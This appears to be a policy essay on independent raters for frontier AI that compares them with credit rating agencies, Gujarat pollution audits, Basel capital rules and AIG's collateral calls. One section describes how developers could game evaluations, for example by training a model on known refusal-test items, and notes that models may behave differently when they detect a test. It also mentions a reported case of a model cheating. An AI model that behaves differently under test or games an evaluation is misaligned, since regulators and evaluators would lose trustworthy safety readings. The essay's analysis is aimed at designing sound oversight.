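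Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, dispute that competition from Fitch changed ratings. Fitch may have gained business in industries whose ratings would have differed anyway. After controlling for such differences between industries, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings, which supports the view that agencies protect their reputations.

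*Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers four agencies' ratings of government debt from 2000 to 2016. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, gained share. DBRS seems to have rated leniently to win business, and tighter regulation of agencies weakened that tendency.

It is uncertain whether competition makes ratings worse, and little of the evidence here suggests that it reliably makes them better. A legislature shouldn't count on it to keep IVOs honest. Competing IVOs have a reason to give customers what they want, and if developers choose the IVO, some of them will want an easy one.

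The evidence about who pays is clearer. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the borrowers and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The paper also reports a randomised experiment that changed how auditors were paid.

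### Assigned auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays an auditor, who measures its pollution in three seasons and sends the results to the state's pollution board.

The formal safeguards were strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, an audit firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably inventing their measurements.

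The experiment covered 473 factories. Duflo and colleagues put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool of money paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for a real audit and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days later.
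- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched these back-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

The other factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The researchers also rechecked some of these factories and found that 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, where they would attract less attention than implausibly low readings.

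The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully for the factories assigned to them under the new rules. The improvement therefore came from the incentives and not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The factories also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones. They had reason to take an honest report seriously, because the pollution board had cut off electricity or water to about a tenth of them at least once in the year before the study. More honest ratings would probably have less effect under a law whose penalties officials rarely impose.

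The study can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every factory under the new rules got all four. Duflo and her co-authors find non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself, and they argue that the changes depend on each other. If factories had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have remained valuable despite the back-checks. Auditors could have kept the higher fees and written the same reports if the researchers hadn't checked their work.

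Gujarat also provides the best evidence on licence revocation, which both the FRONTIER Act and California's panel rely on. The state could already decertify dishonest auditors, yet more than a quarter of readings were false. Revocation can deter false reports only if someone is likely to discover them, and back-checks make discovery likely.

Revoking a licence is also hard when there are few raters. At the end of 2000, 25 years after the SEC began approving credit rating agencies, only three had approval, as the economist White (2009) told a US Senate committee. If only three IVOs had licences and the government revoked one, every developer that used that IVO would have to move to one of the other two, and an official might well tolerate poor work to avoid that.

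### Who pays AI evaluators and lets them in

AI evaluators depend on developers much as the Gujarat auditors depended on factories. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that under the leading IVO proposals, developers would typically choose and pay the IVO. According to Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, many evaluators already do other business with companies whose systems they might assess, and the field has no shared definition of independence or conflict of interest. Fathom supports IVOs, so it has little reason to exaggerate this problem.

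A developer can influence an evaluator without paying a fee. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided free. METR spent them on a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. OpenAI, the company under investigation, therefore supplied both the model METR used to investigate and much of the computing.

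Access may matter even more than money, because an evaluator can find another donor but can't test an unreleased model without its developer's cooperation. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, CalMatters reported. Evaluators also told Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that they had to be careful because they wanted companies to "let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio.

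These statements show that the pressure exists, but not that it has changed a published rating. METR has published findings that developers can't have welcomed, such as those on GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reputation for candour probably helps METR raise money and hire staff. But none of those findings triggered a legal duty. If the next one could force a developer to suspend a product that earns billions of dollars, the developer would have a much stronger reason to look for another evaluator, and METR's record can't show how it would respond to that pressure.

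#### Bans on financial interests

Lawmakers can prohibit the most obvious conflicts of interest, as SB 813 does with payments that depend on the result. This stops a developer from offering a bonus for a good grade, but the independent verification organization (IVO) still knows it may lose next year's contract if it gives a bad one.

The SEC tried a broader rule for credit rating agencies, which barred sales and marketing considerations from influencing a rating. *Let the Markets Fix the Ratings Agencies* objects that every employee has an interest in the agency's success, and that even careful ratings serve this interest because good work attracts business. The objection is partly right. An enforcement officer can find a forbidden payment in the accounts, but proving why an analyst chose one grade over another is much harder. Bans on shareholdings and bonuses are worth having because they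 are easy to enforce, but there is little reason to expect them to remove the pressure Saurous described.

In a September 2026 letter, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators asked that evaluators have full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest, and that companies admit several evaluation groups, each with the same access as the company's own safety staff. Admitting several groups is the most promising of these ideas, because a group that left out a serious problem would risk having another group report it. It would work better if the law guaranteed access, since a developer that admits evaluators voluntarily can stop inviting the strictest one.

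### How a developer can change the result

A developer can also change what the rater measures without influencing the rater. The examples that follow are hypothetical, but the same incentive produced the many Gujarat readings just below the legal limit.

**Splitting.** Under a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, a developer could train two specialised models with 6 × 10²⁵ operations each and link them in one product. Neither would count as a frontier model, although together they used 1.2 × 10²⁶. Two smaller models will often be worse than one large one, so splitting makes sense mainly for developers close to the threshold. Under California's SB 53, splitting doesn't help a company that has already trained one model above the threshold, and the European Commission can designate a split model even if it is below the EU threshold. Because the FRONTIER Act counts later fine-tuning, a developer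 can't stay under the threshold by calling the last part of training an update.

If an IVO reports every six months, a developer could wait for the June report and release its strongest model in July. It might then sell the model for five months before the next regular report. Requiring a rating before each major release would prevent this, but developers would then argue over which releases are major. Thresholds based on money are harder to avoid through timing. The FRONTIER Act adds up revenue over 36 months, so moving a large contract from December to January delays when a growing company crosses the threshold but rarely stops it from crossing.

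How a developer would game a rating depends on what the law rewards. If a high capability score triggers legal duties, the developer gains from a low one. It could give the rater a version with poor software tools, or train the model to fail at the tasks in the test. If the law rewards a low risk rating, the developer will want the model to behave well in the situations the rater tries.

Suppose a rater gives a model 200 requests for help with cyberattacks, and the law requires the model to refuse at least 90 percent of them. The developer has learned 150 of the requests from earlier tests and trained the model on them. The model now refuses 99 percent of those but only 80 percent of the 50 new ones. Its overall score is about 94 percent, so it passes, although it would fail on requests it hasn't seen.

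The rater could catch this by comparing the model's results on the new and old requests, which should be about the same if no one has gamed the rating. The rater would have to keep writing new requests and keep them secret, and a rater competing on price may not spend the money to do so.

In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could switch on its pollution controls for the day. AI models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Unannounced checks on how a model behaves in ordinary use would help with both kinds of evasion, but they require access to the developer's records.

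A legal trigger could also reduce voluntary cooperation. METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI. A company whose product might be suspended over such scores would have good reason to supply only what the law requires. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment is done to satisfy a legal requirement. He added that this can make it harder for assessors to get the support they need for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan, however, thinks strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing merely for show. Both could be right if a law improves the worst evaluations but makes the best ones less open.

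### Having the state assign evaluators

Of the proposed remedies for the conflict of interest, the California panel's suggestion that the state might assign evaluators has the best experimental support. However, the evidence comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, where assignment was tested only in combination with central payment, back-checks and pay for accuracy, so it doesn't show whether assignment alone would work.

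State assignment also changes the effect of competition among IVOs. If developers choose their own IVO, each additional one gives them another chance to find a lenient one. The government can license more IVOs without that risk if it assigns them itself, and having more makes it easier to revoke any one licence.

The money could still come from the industry. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes that companies and governments pay into a common pool, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) similarly recommends a mix of public budgets and industry fees. Gujarat is less useful as a precedent here because the researchers raised the money for its pool themselves.

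Stein and colleagues also looked at who audits nine high-risk industries, mostly in the United States. Public bodies do more of the work where an accident could hurt outsiders, the risks are uncertain, the information is sensitive and checking is expensive. For example, they inspect aircraft closely but leave most testing of radio devices to private auditors. For AI, the study recommends that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical model tests, which might require hundreds of staff in a large jurisdiction. The study didn't measure whether public auditors do better work, but it shows that letting a company pick its own safety inspector would be unusual for an industry with risks like these. The EU has already moved partly in this direction by appointing 60 independent experts in June, according to Stan.

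If officials assign evaluators, an evaluator that no longer needs to please developers may try to please the officials instead, particularly if those officials want to protect a local company or punish an unpopular one. The Gujarat researchers avoided this by assigning auditors at random. Random assignment is harder in AI, because few organisations can test a frontier model and a new evaluator needs time to learn a company's systems. Appointing each evaluator for a fixed term of several years that the developer can't cut short might be a reasonable compromise.

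Paying for accuracy would also be harder with AI ratings than with credit ratings. The Manhattan Institute published a proposal to link penalties to the fees that credit rating agencies receive. AI catastrophes are too rare to base such penalties on what happens after a rating, but a second rater can repeat the test without waiting for a disaster.

Noise makes it hard to base one rater's pay on a second rater's results. Suppose the first rater reports that a model completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and the second finds 6 of 10. This difference could easily be due to chance, so it would be unfair to cut the first rater's pay. Chance would be a very unlikely explanation if the results were 30 of 100 and 60 of 100. In Gujarat, the researchers could average several pollutants across many factories, which made a dishonest auditor easier to recognise.

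There would be far fewer AI audits. If the FRONTIER Act covered six very large developers with two reports a year each, checking 20 percent of the reports would mean only two or three checks a year across all the IVOs, too few to judge any one IVO. But with 12 reports a year, the government could have a second rater repeat the most important tests from every report.

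## What rating-based rules did to the financial cycle

Slow or lenient raters misjudge borrowers, but a rule that relies on ratings can cause problems even when every rating is right, because it can make many lenders react to the same bad news in the same way at once. The evidence for this comes from banks, insurers and bond markets, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

When agencies downgrade many companies in a recession, rating-based rules make lenders hold more capital against those companies' debts or sell the debts. If many lenders cut lending at the same time, healthy companies also find it harder to borrow. Some then get into trouble they would otherwise have avoided, and agencies downgrade them too. There is much less evidence about what such rules do in a boom.

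### One downgrade under the Basel rules

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (2006) is the full text of Basel II, a set of bank standards that a committee of central banks and bank supervisors wrote and governments turn into national law. Under Basel II's "standardised approach", a bank gives each loan a risk weight that depends on the borrower's outside rating. It multiplies the loan by the weight and must hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of the result.

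Suppose a bank has lent $100 million to a company rated A. The risk weight is 50 percent, so the bank needs capital equal to 8 percent of $50 million, or $4 million. An agency then downgrades the company to BBB+, which raises the weight to 100 percent and the required capital to $8 million. The bank has to find another $4 million, even though it hasn't lost any money on the loan and the company may still be paying on time. In a recession, other banks will be looking for capital too.

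These weights are in the edition of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Standardised approach* that took effect in December 2019. They had lasted that long because the Basel III reforms at first left the standardised approach unchanged, as the banking handbook *Basel IV* (2018) explains. The current edition, effective since January 2023, has a lower weight for companies in the BBB range.

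| Company's rating | Weight under Basel II | Capital for a $100 million loan | Current weight | Capital for the same loan now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA to AA− | 20% | $1.6 million | 20% | $1.6 million |
| A+ to A− | 50% | $4 million | 50% | $4 million |
| BBB+ to BBB− | 100% | $8 million | 75% | $6 million |
| BB+ to BB− | 100% | $8 million | 100% | $8 million |
| Below BB− | 150% | $12 million | 150% | $12 million |
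| Unrated | 100% | $8 million | 100% | $8 million |

The downgrade from A to BBB+ now requires the bank to hold $2 million of extra capital instead of $4 million. But the lower weight also means that the requirement rises when the company drops below investment grade. Under Basel II, a company could fall five notches, from BBB+ to BB−, without any change in the capital its bank needed.

The current rules also require banks to check each rating themselves. If a bank finds that a loan is riskier than its rating implies, it must use a higher weight, but the check can never lower the weight. In countries that don't allow outside ratings in bank rules, the weight for most companies is 100 percent whatever happens to their ratings. Those countries may allow a weight of 65 percent for companies that the bank itself judges to be investment grade and that have securities listed on an exchange.

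### From bank capital to lending

A capital requirement affects borrowers when a bank has little capital to spare. For example, a hypothetical bank has $2 billion of loans to companies rated A and $80 million of capital, exactly what Basel II requires. Agencies then downgrade companies that owe a quarter of the $2 billion to BBB+. The bank now needs $60 million for the loans still rated A and $40 million for the rest, so it is $20 million short.

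The bank could sell new shares, but investors may pay very little for them in a recession. Otherwise it has to lend less. Each $100 million of A-rated loans that it doesn't renew frees only $4 million of capital, so it would have to cut $500 million of them, a quarter of all its lending. Cutting BBB+ loans frees twice as much capital per dollar, so $250 million would be enough. The bank therefore has a reason to drop the companies that have just become weaker and may have the most trouble finding another lender.

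Recessions also bring losses, which reduce the capital a bank already has. *Cyclical implications of the Basel II capital standards* (Kashyap and Stein, 2004) separates the two effects using the example of a bank with $100 million of loans and $8 million of capital. Borrowers default on $10 million of the loans and the bank loses 45 percent of that, which leaves it with $3.5 million of capital. The other borrowers' ratings get worse, and the capital requirement on the remaining $90 million of loans rises from 8 to 10 percent. The bank now needs $9 million of capital and is $5.5 million short.

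Under the older Basel I rules, the requirement would have stayed at 8 percent and the bank would have been $3.7 million short. In this example, defaults cause about two thirds of the shortfall, and tying the requirement to risk causes the rest.

#### How much requirements would have risen

Basel II has a second method, the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, in which banks estimate the risk of default themselves and enter it into a formula. Kashyap and Stein simulated how much capital this formula would have required between December 1998 and December 2002, when the US and European economies slowed sharply. They kept the loans the same to separate the effect of the rule from the bank's response to it.

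Kashyap and Stein first estimated default risk from the S&P ratings of 3,599 companies. When they excluded companies after default, required capital generally rose by 30 to 45 percent. They concluded that moving from Basel I to Basel II might almost double the pressure that recessions put on bank capital.

They then repeated the exercise with a model from the consulting firm KMV that estimates default risk from market data. For companies that started as investment grade, required capital rose by 83 percent on the KMV model and 44 percent on S&P's ratings, though the comparison is rough because the samples differed. A study by Jordan, Peek and Rosengren, which Kashyap and Stein summarise, also found a larger increase with KMV's model. Between 1996 and 2001, the maximum increases were about 20 percent with S&P ratings and 280 percent with KMV's model. Rating agencies' slowness therefore protects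 banks from some of the swings in capital requirements, although it also makes the agencies late to warn of defaults.

For companies that KMV already considered weak in 1998, required capital rose by only 3 percent. Loans to these companies needed so much capital at the start that the requirement could rise little further unless the borrowers defaulted. Banks with the safest borrowers faced the largest proportional rise, because those borrowers' credit quality could decline more.

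The results also depend on how researchers treat missing companies. About 15 percent of the S&P sample disappeared without a recorded default, perhaps because of mergers or because nobody recorded the default. Kashyap and Stein assumed that the ratings of these companies would have changed as those of similar companies did, and got a rise of 31 percent for the whole sample. When they assumed that the ratings would have stayed the same, the rise was 23 percent. (The research began as a consulting project for Deutsche Bank, which had an interest in the outcome of the Basel negotiations.)

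None of these figures comes from the standardised table of weights. One study in Kashyap and Stein's survey, by Segoviano and Lowe, compared the two approaches using the customers of large Mexican banks after March 1995. Excluding loans with the worst grade, required capital rose by up to 57 percent under an early version of the IRB formula but only 16 percent under the standardised approach. Under a table with a few wide steps, many downgrades can leave required capital unchanged, but those that cross a step raise it sharply.

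#### What banks did

Behn, Haselmann and Wachtel (2013) tested whether banks lend less because of such a rule, which simulations can't show. When a recession came, banks in Germany had moved only some of their loans to the IRB approach. Many companies had loans from several of these banks, so the researchers could compare loans to the same company at the same time under the new and old approaches.

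Banks reduced IRB loans by about 3.5 percent more than loans under the old approach. Total borrowing also fell by 5 to 10 percent more at companies that relied on IRB loans than at companies that relied on loans under the old approach, so the first group didn't fully replace the lost money elsewhere. This is strong evidence about the rule, because a company's prospects are the same whichever bank is lending to it. It is weaker evidence about outside ratings, because banks produced the IRB estimates themselves.

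One objection is that sensible banks will hold spare capital in good times. Kashyap and Stein agree that this helps but think it can't solve the problem. A bank decides how much spare capital to hold based on the future it expects, and a recession is usually worse than expected. They compare the bank to a household that has saved a reasonable amount but still has to spend less after a long layoff. They also cite Peek and Rosengren's finding that in New England during the 1990–91 recession, the banks that lost the most capital cut their lending the most.

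Kashyap and Stein accept that riskier loans should require more capital when a bank is choosing between two borrowers at the same moment. They disagree with applying the same rule to one borrower in both good and bad times. If regulators insist that banks be as safe in a recession as in a boom, lending has to absorb the whole shock. They would accept a somewhat higher chance of bank failure in a recession in return for more lending. The later countercyclical capital buffer has a similar purpose.

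### Insurers that had to sell

Some investors sell a bond when it is downgraded. US rules either prohibit insurers from owning speculative-grade bonds or require them to hold a lot of capital against those bonds. Insurers own more than a third of investment-grade corporate bonds, so when a bond is downgraded to speculative grade, many of its owners may want to sell at the same time and may not find enough buyers.

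Ellul, Jotikasthira and Lundblad (2009), in *Regulatory Pressure and Fire Sales in the Corporate Bond Markets*, tested this with insurers' transactions from 2001 to 2005. Insurers that the rules constrained more tightly were more likely to sell downgraded bonds. All insurers could see the same downgrade, so bad news about the bond's issuer can't easily explain the difference.

Prices provide another test. Suppose a bond trades at $100 before a downgrade, and the company's weaker prospects reduce the bond's value to $95. If insurers then have to sell quickly, the price might drop to $88 and return to $95 once other investors find the money to buy. A fall caused only by bad news would not reverse. Ellul and colleagues found that prices fell and then recovered for the bonds that insurers were most likely to have to sell. The effect appeared larger when insurers were in financial difficulty and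 other possible buyers were short of capital.

A temporary fall in price can still do lasting harm. In the example, an insurer that sold at $88 has lost $7 more than the bad news justified, and the buyer gains when the price recovers. If the company that issued the bond has to borrow while the price is low, investors will also demand a higher return on its new bonds. But if it doesn't need money until prices recover, the forced sales may hardly affect it. The study is therefore better evidence that rating-based rules disturb bond prices than that they deepen recessions.

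### AIG's collateral calls

Private contracts can also contain rating triggers. American International Group (AIG), a large insurer, had sold credit default swaps, contracts that required it to compensate investors if certain debts, many of them bundles of mortgage-related securities, lost value. The contracts also required AIG to post collateral, meaning cash or other assets that the investors could keep if AIG failed to pay. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, AIG owed more collateral when the insured assets lost value and when its own condition worsened.

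Each investor had good reason to want this protection, because a promise from a weaker company is worth less. But they could all demand collateral at once, when AIG could least afford it.

ThinkAdvisor's *What AIG Said About Ratings In Its Last 10-Q* (2008) reports that in August 2008 AIG estimated that downgrades like those that came the following month could let investors ask for more than $14 billion in additional collateral. AIG also warned that some contracts might end at a high cost. In mid-September, Moody's cut AIG's rating two notches, from Aa3 to A2, and S&P cut it three, from AA− to A−, which still left AIG comfortably investment grade.

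According to ProPublica, the downgrade forced AIG to raise another $14.5 billion in collateral. S&P had cut the rating partly because of AIG's "reduced flexibility in meeting additional collateral needs", so the downgrade worsened a problem that had helped cause it. The day after the downgrade, 16 September, the Federal Reserve pledged $85 billion to save the company.

The rating triggers didn't cause AIG's original losses. By August, AIG had reported $26.2 billion of unrealised losses on the swaps, and it owed collateral because the mortgage assets had fallen in value. The FCIC, the commission that investigated the financial crisis, also describes other problems, including lenders who were nervous about the company and its mortgage-related securities. AIG might well have needed rescuing without any downgrade.

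But the rating triggers left AIG much less time. FCIC reports that the agencies had warned of a downgrade, which could lead to billions in new collateral calls. A downgrade would also have activated "liquidity puts", clauses that let investors return securities for cash. Federal Reserve officials told GAO that AIG's ratings were a critical consideration in the rescue, because more downgrades would have further strained its cash. The government therefore had to consider how to protect AIG's rating as well as the company.

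None of this required a bank or insurance regulator to act. Such contracts would remain in place even if a legislature removed every rating from its laws.

### Whether ratings themselves follow the cycle

A rating-based rule can amplify a recession only if enough ratings fall during it. Agencies say they look past temporary conditions, and some research supports them. Amato and Furfine's *Are credit ratings procyclical?* (2003) used annual data on all US companies rated by S&P and, after accounting for each company's business and financial risks, found little evidence that ratings overall were pro-cyclical.

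When Amato and Furfine looked only at new ratings and rating changes, however, they found that these responded too strongly to the business cycle. Both findings can be true because most ratings stay the same in a given year. If an agency keeps 95 companies' ratings unchanged and rates five too harshly, the average hardly moves, but the five may lose access to credit. The result for new and changed ratings is more worrying for rules that take effect when a bond crosses a threshold, such as those on insurers. For a bank's total capital requirement, the many unchanged ratings matter as well.

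The agencies were less restrained with governments in the East Asian crisis. Ferri, Liu and Stiglitz argue in *The Procyclical Role of Rating Agencies* that agencies failed to predict the crisis, then became too conservative and downgraded the affected countries by more than their economic decline justified. In their account, these downgrades raised the cost of borrowing abroad and helped cut off foreign capital. The size of this overreaction depends on how one measures the ratings the countries deserved. If they are right, the ratings themselves amplified the slump, apart from any effect of the rules.

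Later evidence on banks is more reassuring. Banque de France's *Are credit ratings procyclical?* examined the six largest French banks during the Covid crisis. Agencies downgraded many companies in 2020, but the banks' average risk weights did not rise significantly. The central bank also concluded from earlier research that ratings are less procyclical than market measures of credit risk, such as the extra interest investors demand on risky bonds.

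A stable average doesn't prove that borrowers were unaffected. Kashyap and Stein point out that a bank's average can stay the same because the bank has stopped lending to its riskier customers, which is the response that worries them. Still, the French result is a reason not to assume that every wave of downgrades leads to a shortage of capital.

Correcting the ratings would solve only part of the problem. Even if an agency's downgrades in a recession exactly matched the true increase in default risk, banks would still need more capital just when it was scarce, and insurers would still have to sell bonds together. The rule would amplify the slump without any error by the agency. If agencies overreact, as Ferri and colleagues think they did in East Asia, the rule passes that error on to everyone it binds. And if ratings are inflated in a boom and then suddenly corrected, more of the downgrades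 will come at once.

The German study best isolates the rule's contribution because it compares loans to the same company under different rules. The insurance study does this nearly as well by comparing investors that faced the same downgrade under different degrees of pressure. AIG's case can't separate the causes, since the company's losses, downgrades and collateral calls all made one another worse.

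### When the effect was large

The damage depends first on how many ratings fall at the same time. If agencies had downgraded only $40 million of the invented bank's $2 billion of loans from A to BBB+, the bank would have needed $1.6 million of extra capital, which it might have covered from ordinary profits. Downgrades of $500 million required $20 million. Agencies that watch the same economic conditions and use similar methods will often downgrade many borrowers in the same months, even if each decision is reasonable.

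Steeper steps increase the capital a bank needs after each of those downgrades. Under the current Basel weights, the same bank would be $10 million short instead of $20 million. The effect also depends on the borrowers' initial ratings. Under Basel II, a recession that moved companies from BBB+ to BB− would have left the standardised requirement unchanged, while a much milder one that moved them from A− to BBB+ would have doubled it. This may be one reason studies of different banks and recessions find such different effects.

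A rule's effect also depends on who else is free to buy or lend. A downgraded bond may not lose much value if pension funds or other investors can buy it from the insurers. Prices fell most when those other buyers were also short of capital. A company that loses a loan from one bank can go to another, unless the same rule is making all the banks cut back. A rule that binds one small group of investors is therefore much less dangerous than one that binds most of the market, even if its threshold is just as sharp.

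None of these studies varied the conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most. But AIG's case suggests that the time a company has to raise money can be decisive. By August 2008, according to ProPublica, AIG had posted $16.5 billion in collateral, more than half of it over two years, and in May it had raised $20 billion from private investors. After the September downgrade, it had only days to find almost as much collateral again.

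## Whether rating-based rules would amplify booms and slumps in AI

In frontier AI, investment, model releases and competitive pressure tend to rise and fall together. Revenue from a strong model attracts investors, whose money pays for the computing behind the next model. Each release also pushes rivals to respond. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* describes such a moment in June 2026, when Anthropic released its first public model as capable as Mythos. The company's annualised revenue had just passed $47 billion, and it was preparing to go public.

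The same links can work in reverse. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had a weak debut, and the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged from two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below plan, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. OpenAI had also recently cut the size of its latest funding round and its target valuation. Nvidia and Oracle rely on OpenAI as a major customer, so weak sales at OpenAI can also reduce spending on chips and data centres.

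A rating-based rule would amplify booms and slumps in AI if it loosened duties during an upswing or tightened them during a downturn. Predictions about whether a rule would do this rest on reasoning rather than measurement, and the evidence from finance and from 2026 can test them only indirectly.

### The direction depends on what the rater measures

Suppose a law adds security duties once a model's capability rating passes a fixed threshold. In a boom, developers train stronger models sooner, so more models cross the threshold and more developers have to spend time and money on compliance, which dampens the boom. In a slump, developers get no relief from these duties, because a model doesn't lose abilities when its developer's revenue falls.

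A threshold that moved with the best models would avoid most of this effect. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as models no more than a year behind the best ones. A legal threshold based on that definition would rise as fast as the best models improved, so a boom wouldn't by itself bring more models under the duty.

The effect of risk ratings that respond to incidents is harder to predict. Incidents probably become more common in a boom, when developers run more agents and rush more. But investors can react within a day, while raters need weeks and officials may need longer. Suppose a serious incident happens at the height of a boom, and investors start to pull back two months later. A duty that takes effect one month after the incident cools the boom, but the same duty after five months burdens developers that are already short of money. Rating delay alone can therefore make a stabilising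 rule pro-cyclical.

Risk ratings also depend on what developers spend on safeguards. A developer that cuts its security staff to save money in a slump could get a worse rating, which would bring new duties when it can least afford them. This is the closest parallel to a bank that needs more capital in a recession. In a boom, developers have more money for safeguards but less time, so it isn't clear whether their ratings would improve or worsen.

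Raters may also become more lenient in a boom, because a good rating is worth more when it lets the developer sell more. Credit rating agencies already face pressure to be lenient with AI companies. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI*, an opinion piece, cites a Financial Times report that Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs were lobbying the agencies to rate Anthropic and OpenAI investment grade once they listed on the stock market. In late October, before Anthropic listed, its bonds were still rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. These ratings concern a company's ability to repay its debts, and safety raters might respond differently to pressure.

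| What determines the rating | In a boom | In a slump | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, against a fixed threshold | More models cross it and duties tighten | Duties stay | Dampens the boom, gives no relief in the slump |
| Capability, against a threshold that follows the best model | Little change | Little change | Roughly neutral |
| Incidents, with a short rating delay | Duties tighten | Few new duties | Dampens the boom |
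| Incidents, with a long rating delay | Little change | Duties tighten | Deepens the slump |
| Spending on safeguards | Unclear | Cuts worsen ratings and duties tighten | Deepens the slump |
| Any of these, with a lenient rater | Duties loosen | Raters may turn strict after a scandal | Amplifies both |

### When one test catches several developers

In finance, the damage depended first on how many ratings fell at once. Frontier AI has only a few large developers, so three or four simultaneous suspensions could cover most of the market.

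Suppose six developers each have a 10 percent chance of failing an assessment in any half-year. If their failures are independent, the chance that three or more fail in the same half-year is about 1.6 percent. If they instead all take the same test and share the same weaknesses, so that either all six fail or none do, the chance that all six fail is 10 percent. An average of 0.6 developers fail per half-year in both cases, but disruption to the whole industry is much more likely in the second case.

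A change in the test can have the same effect. When METR corrected its statistical mistake in March 2026, its estimates for recent models all fell together. A correction in the other direction could have moved several developers above a legal threshold on the same day, even though their models had not changed.

A suspension would also affect many customers at once, because many unrelated businesses use the same few models. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank paper, warns that the failure of a single model could cause thousands of correlated losses, as a terrorist attack or a pandemic does. A suspension would disrupt the same businesses even if the model had done no harm.

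The July text of the FRONTIER Act would limit this risk somewhat. Developers could retain different IVOs with different methods, and the six-monthly reports need not fall on the same date. An official would also have to decide on each emergency order and could avoid suspending several models at once if they posed different degrees of danger.

### Early releases and higher thresholds

If lawmakers announce a threshold in advance, developers have a reason to release models before it takes effect. Suppose a new testing duty applies to models released after 1 January. A developer with a release planned for March could bring it forward to December by cutting short its own tests. Its rivals might then do the same to avoid losing customers. The law would intensify the boom just before it took effect, and a gap in releases would follow.

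Developers would gain little from rushing a release if the duty also covered models already on sale. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, for example, could suspend a model no matter when its developer released it. Developers also have other reasons to hurry. Anthropic released Fable 5 close to its planned share sale, but that isn't evidence that any law caused a rush.

A common start date would make developers act at the same time, as downgrades did with insurers, who sold bonds for less than they were worth. The likely harm in AI is instead that developers would release models with less testing.

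Developers could also lobby for higher coverage thresholds. In a boom they have more money for lobbying, and officials have more to lose by slowing a growing industry. After a disaster, political pressure may favor lower thresholds instead. Under the July FRONTIER text, officials could loosen coverage in a boom but would need Congress to tighten it again. A higher threshold would leave fewer developers bound by the rule in the next slump, so raising thresholds would mainly amplify booms.

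But large developers don't always want looser rules. Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson told the Los Angeles Times (*Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had grown large enough to encourage regulation and control its form, which could keep competitors out. If he is right, the largest developers might oppose a higher threshold that exempted their smaller rivals.

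### What a suspension would cost a developer

A suspension order is more abrupt than any step in the Basel table of risk weights. A bank that needed more capital after a downgrade could keep lending, but a full suspension would stop all sales of a model.

The developer's costs would fall by much less. Anthropic's revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while its infrastructure costs are largely fixed, according to its S-1, the document a company files with the SEC before it sells shares to the public. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warned in the filing that slower growth than it expected could strain its cash and raise the risk of default. Its agreements to buy computing from SpaceX's AI business will together cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expected in December 2026, according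 to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. Suppose a model that brought in half of that were suspended for 130 days, as in the invented FRONTIER Act case, and no customer switched to an older Anthropic model. The company would lose roughly $12 billion in sales. But it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and its share sale later raised another $81 billion. It could absorb this loss for months without borrowing, whereas AIG had days to find its collateral.

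Higher borrowing costs would matter even less at first. An extra percentage point of interest on $20 billion of debt would cost $200 million a year, about one day's revenue. The larger danger is that investors would expect slower growth for years, because Anthropic made its commitments expecting growth to continue. It has agreed to pay for around $450 billion of cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly in contracts it can't cancel, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Zvi quotes. Zvi puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

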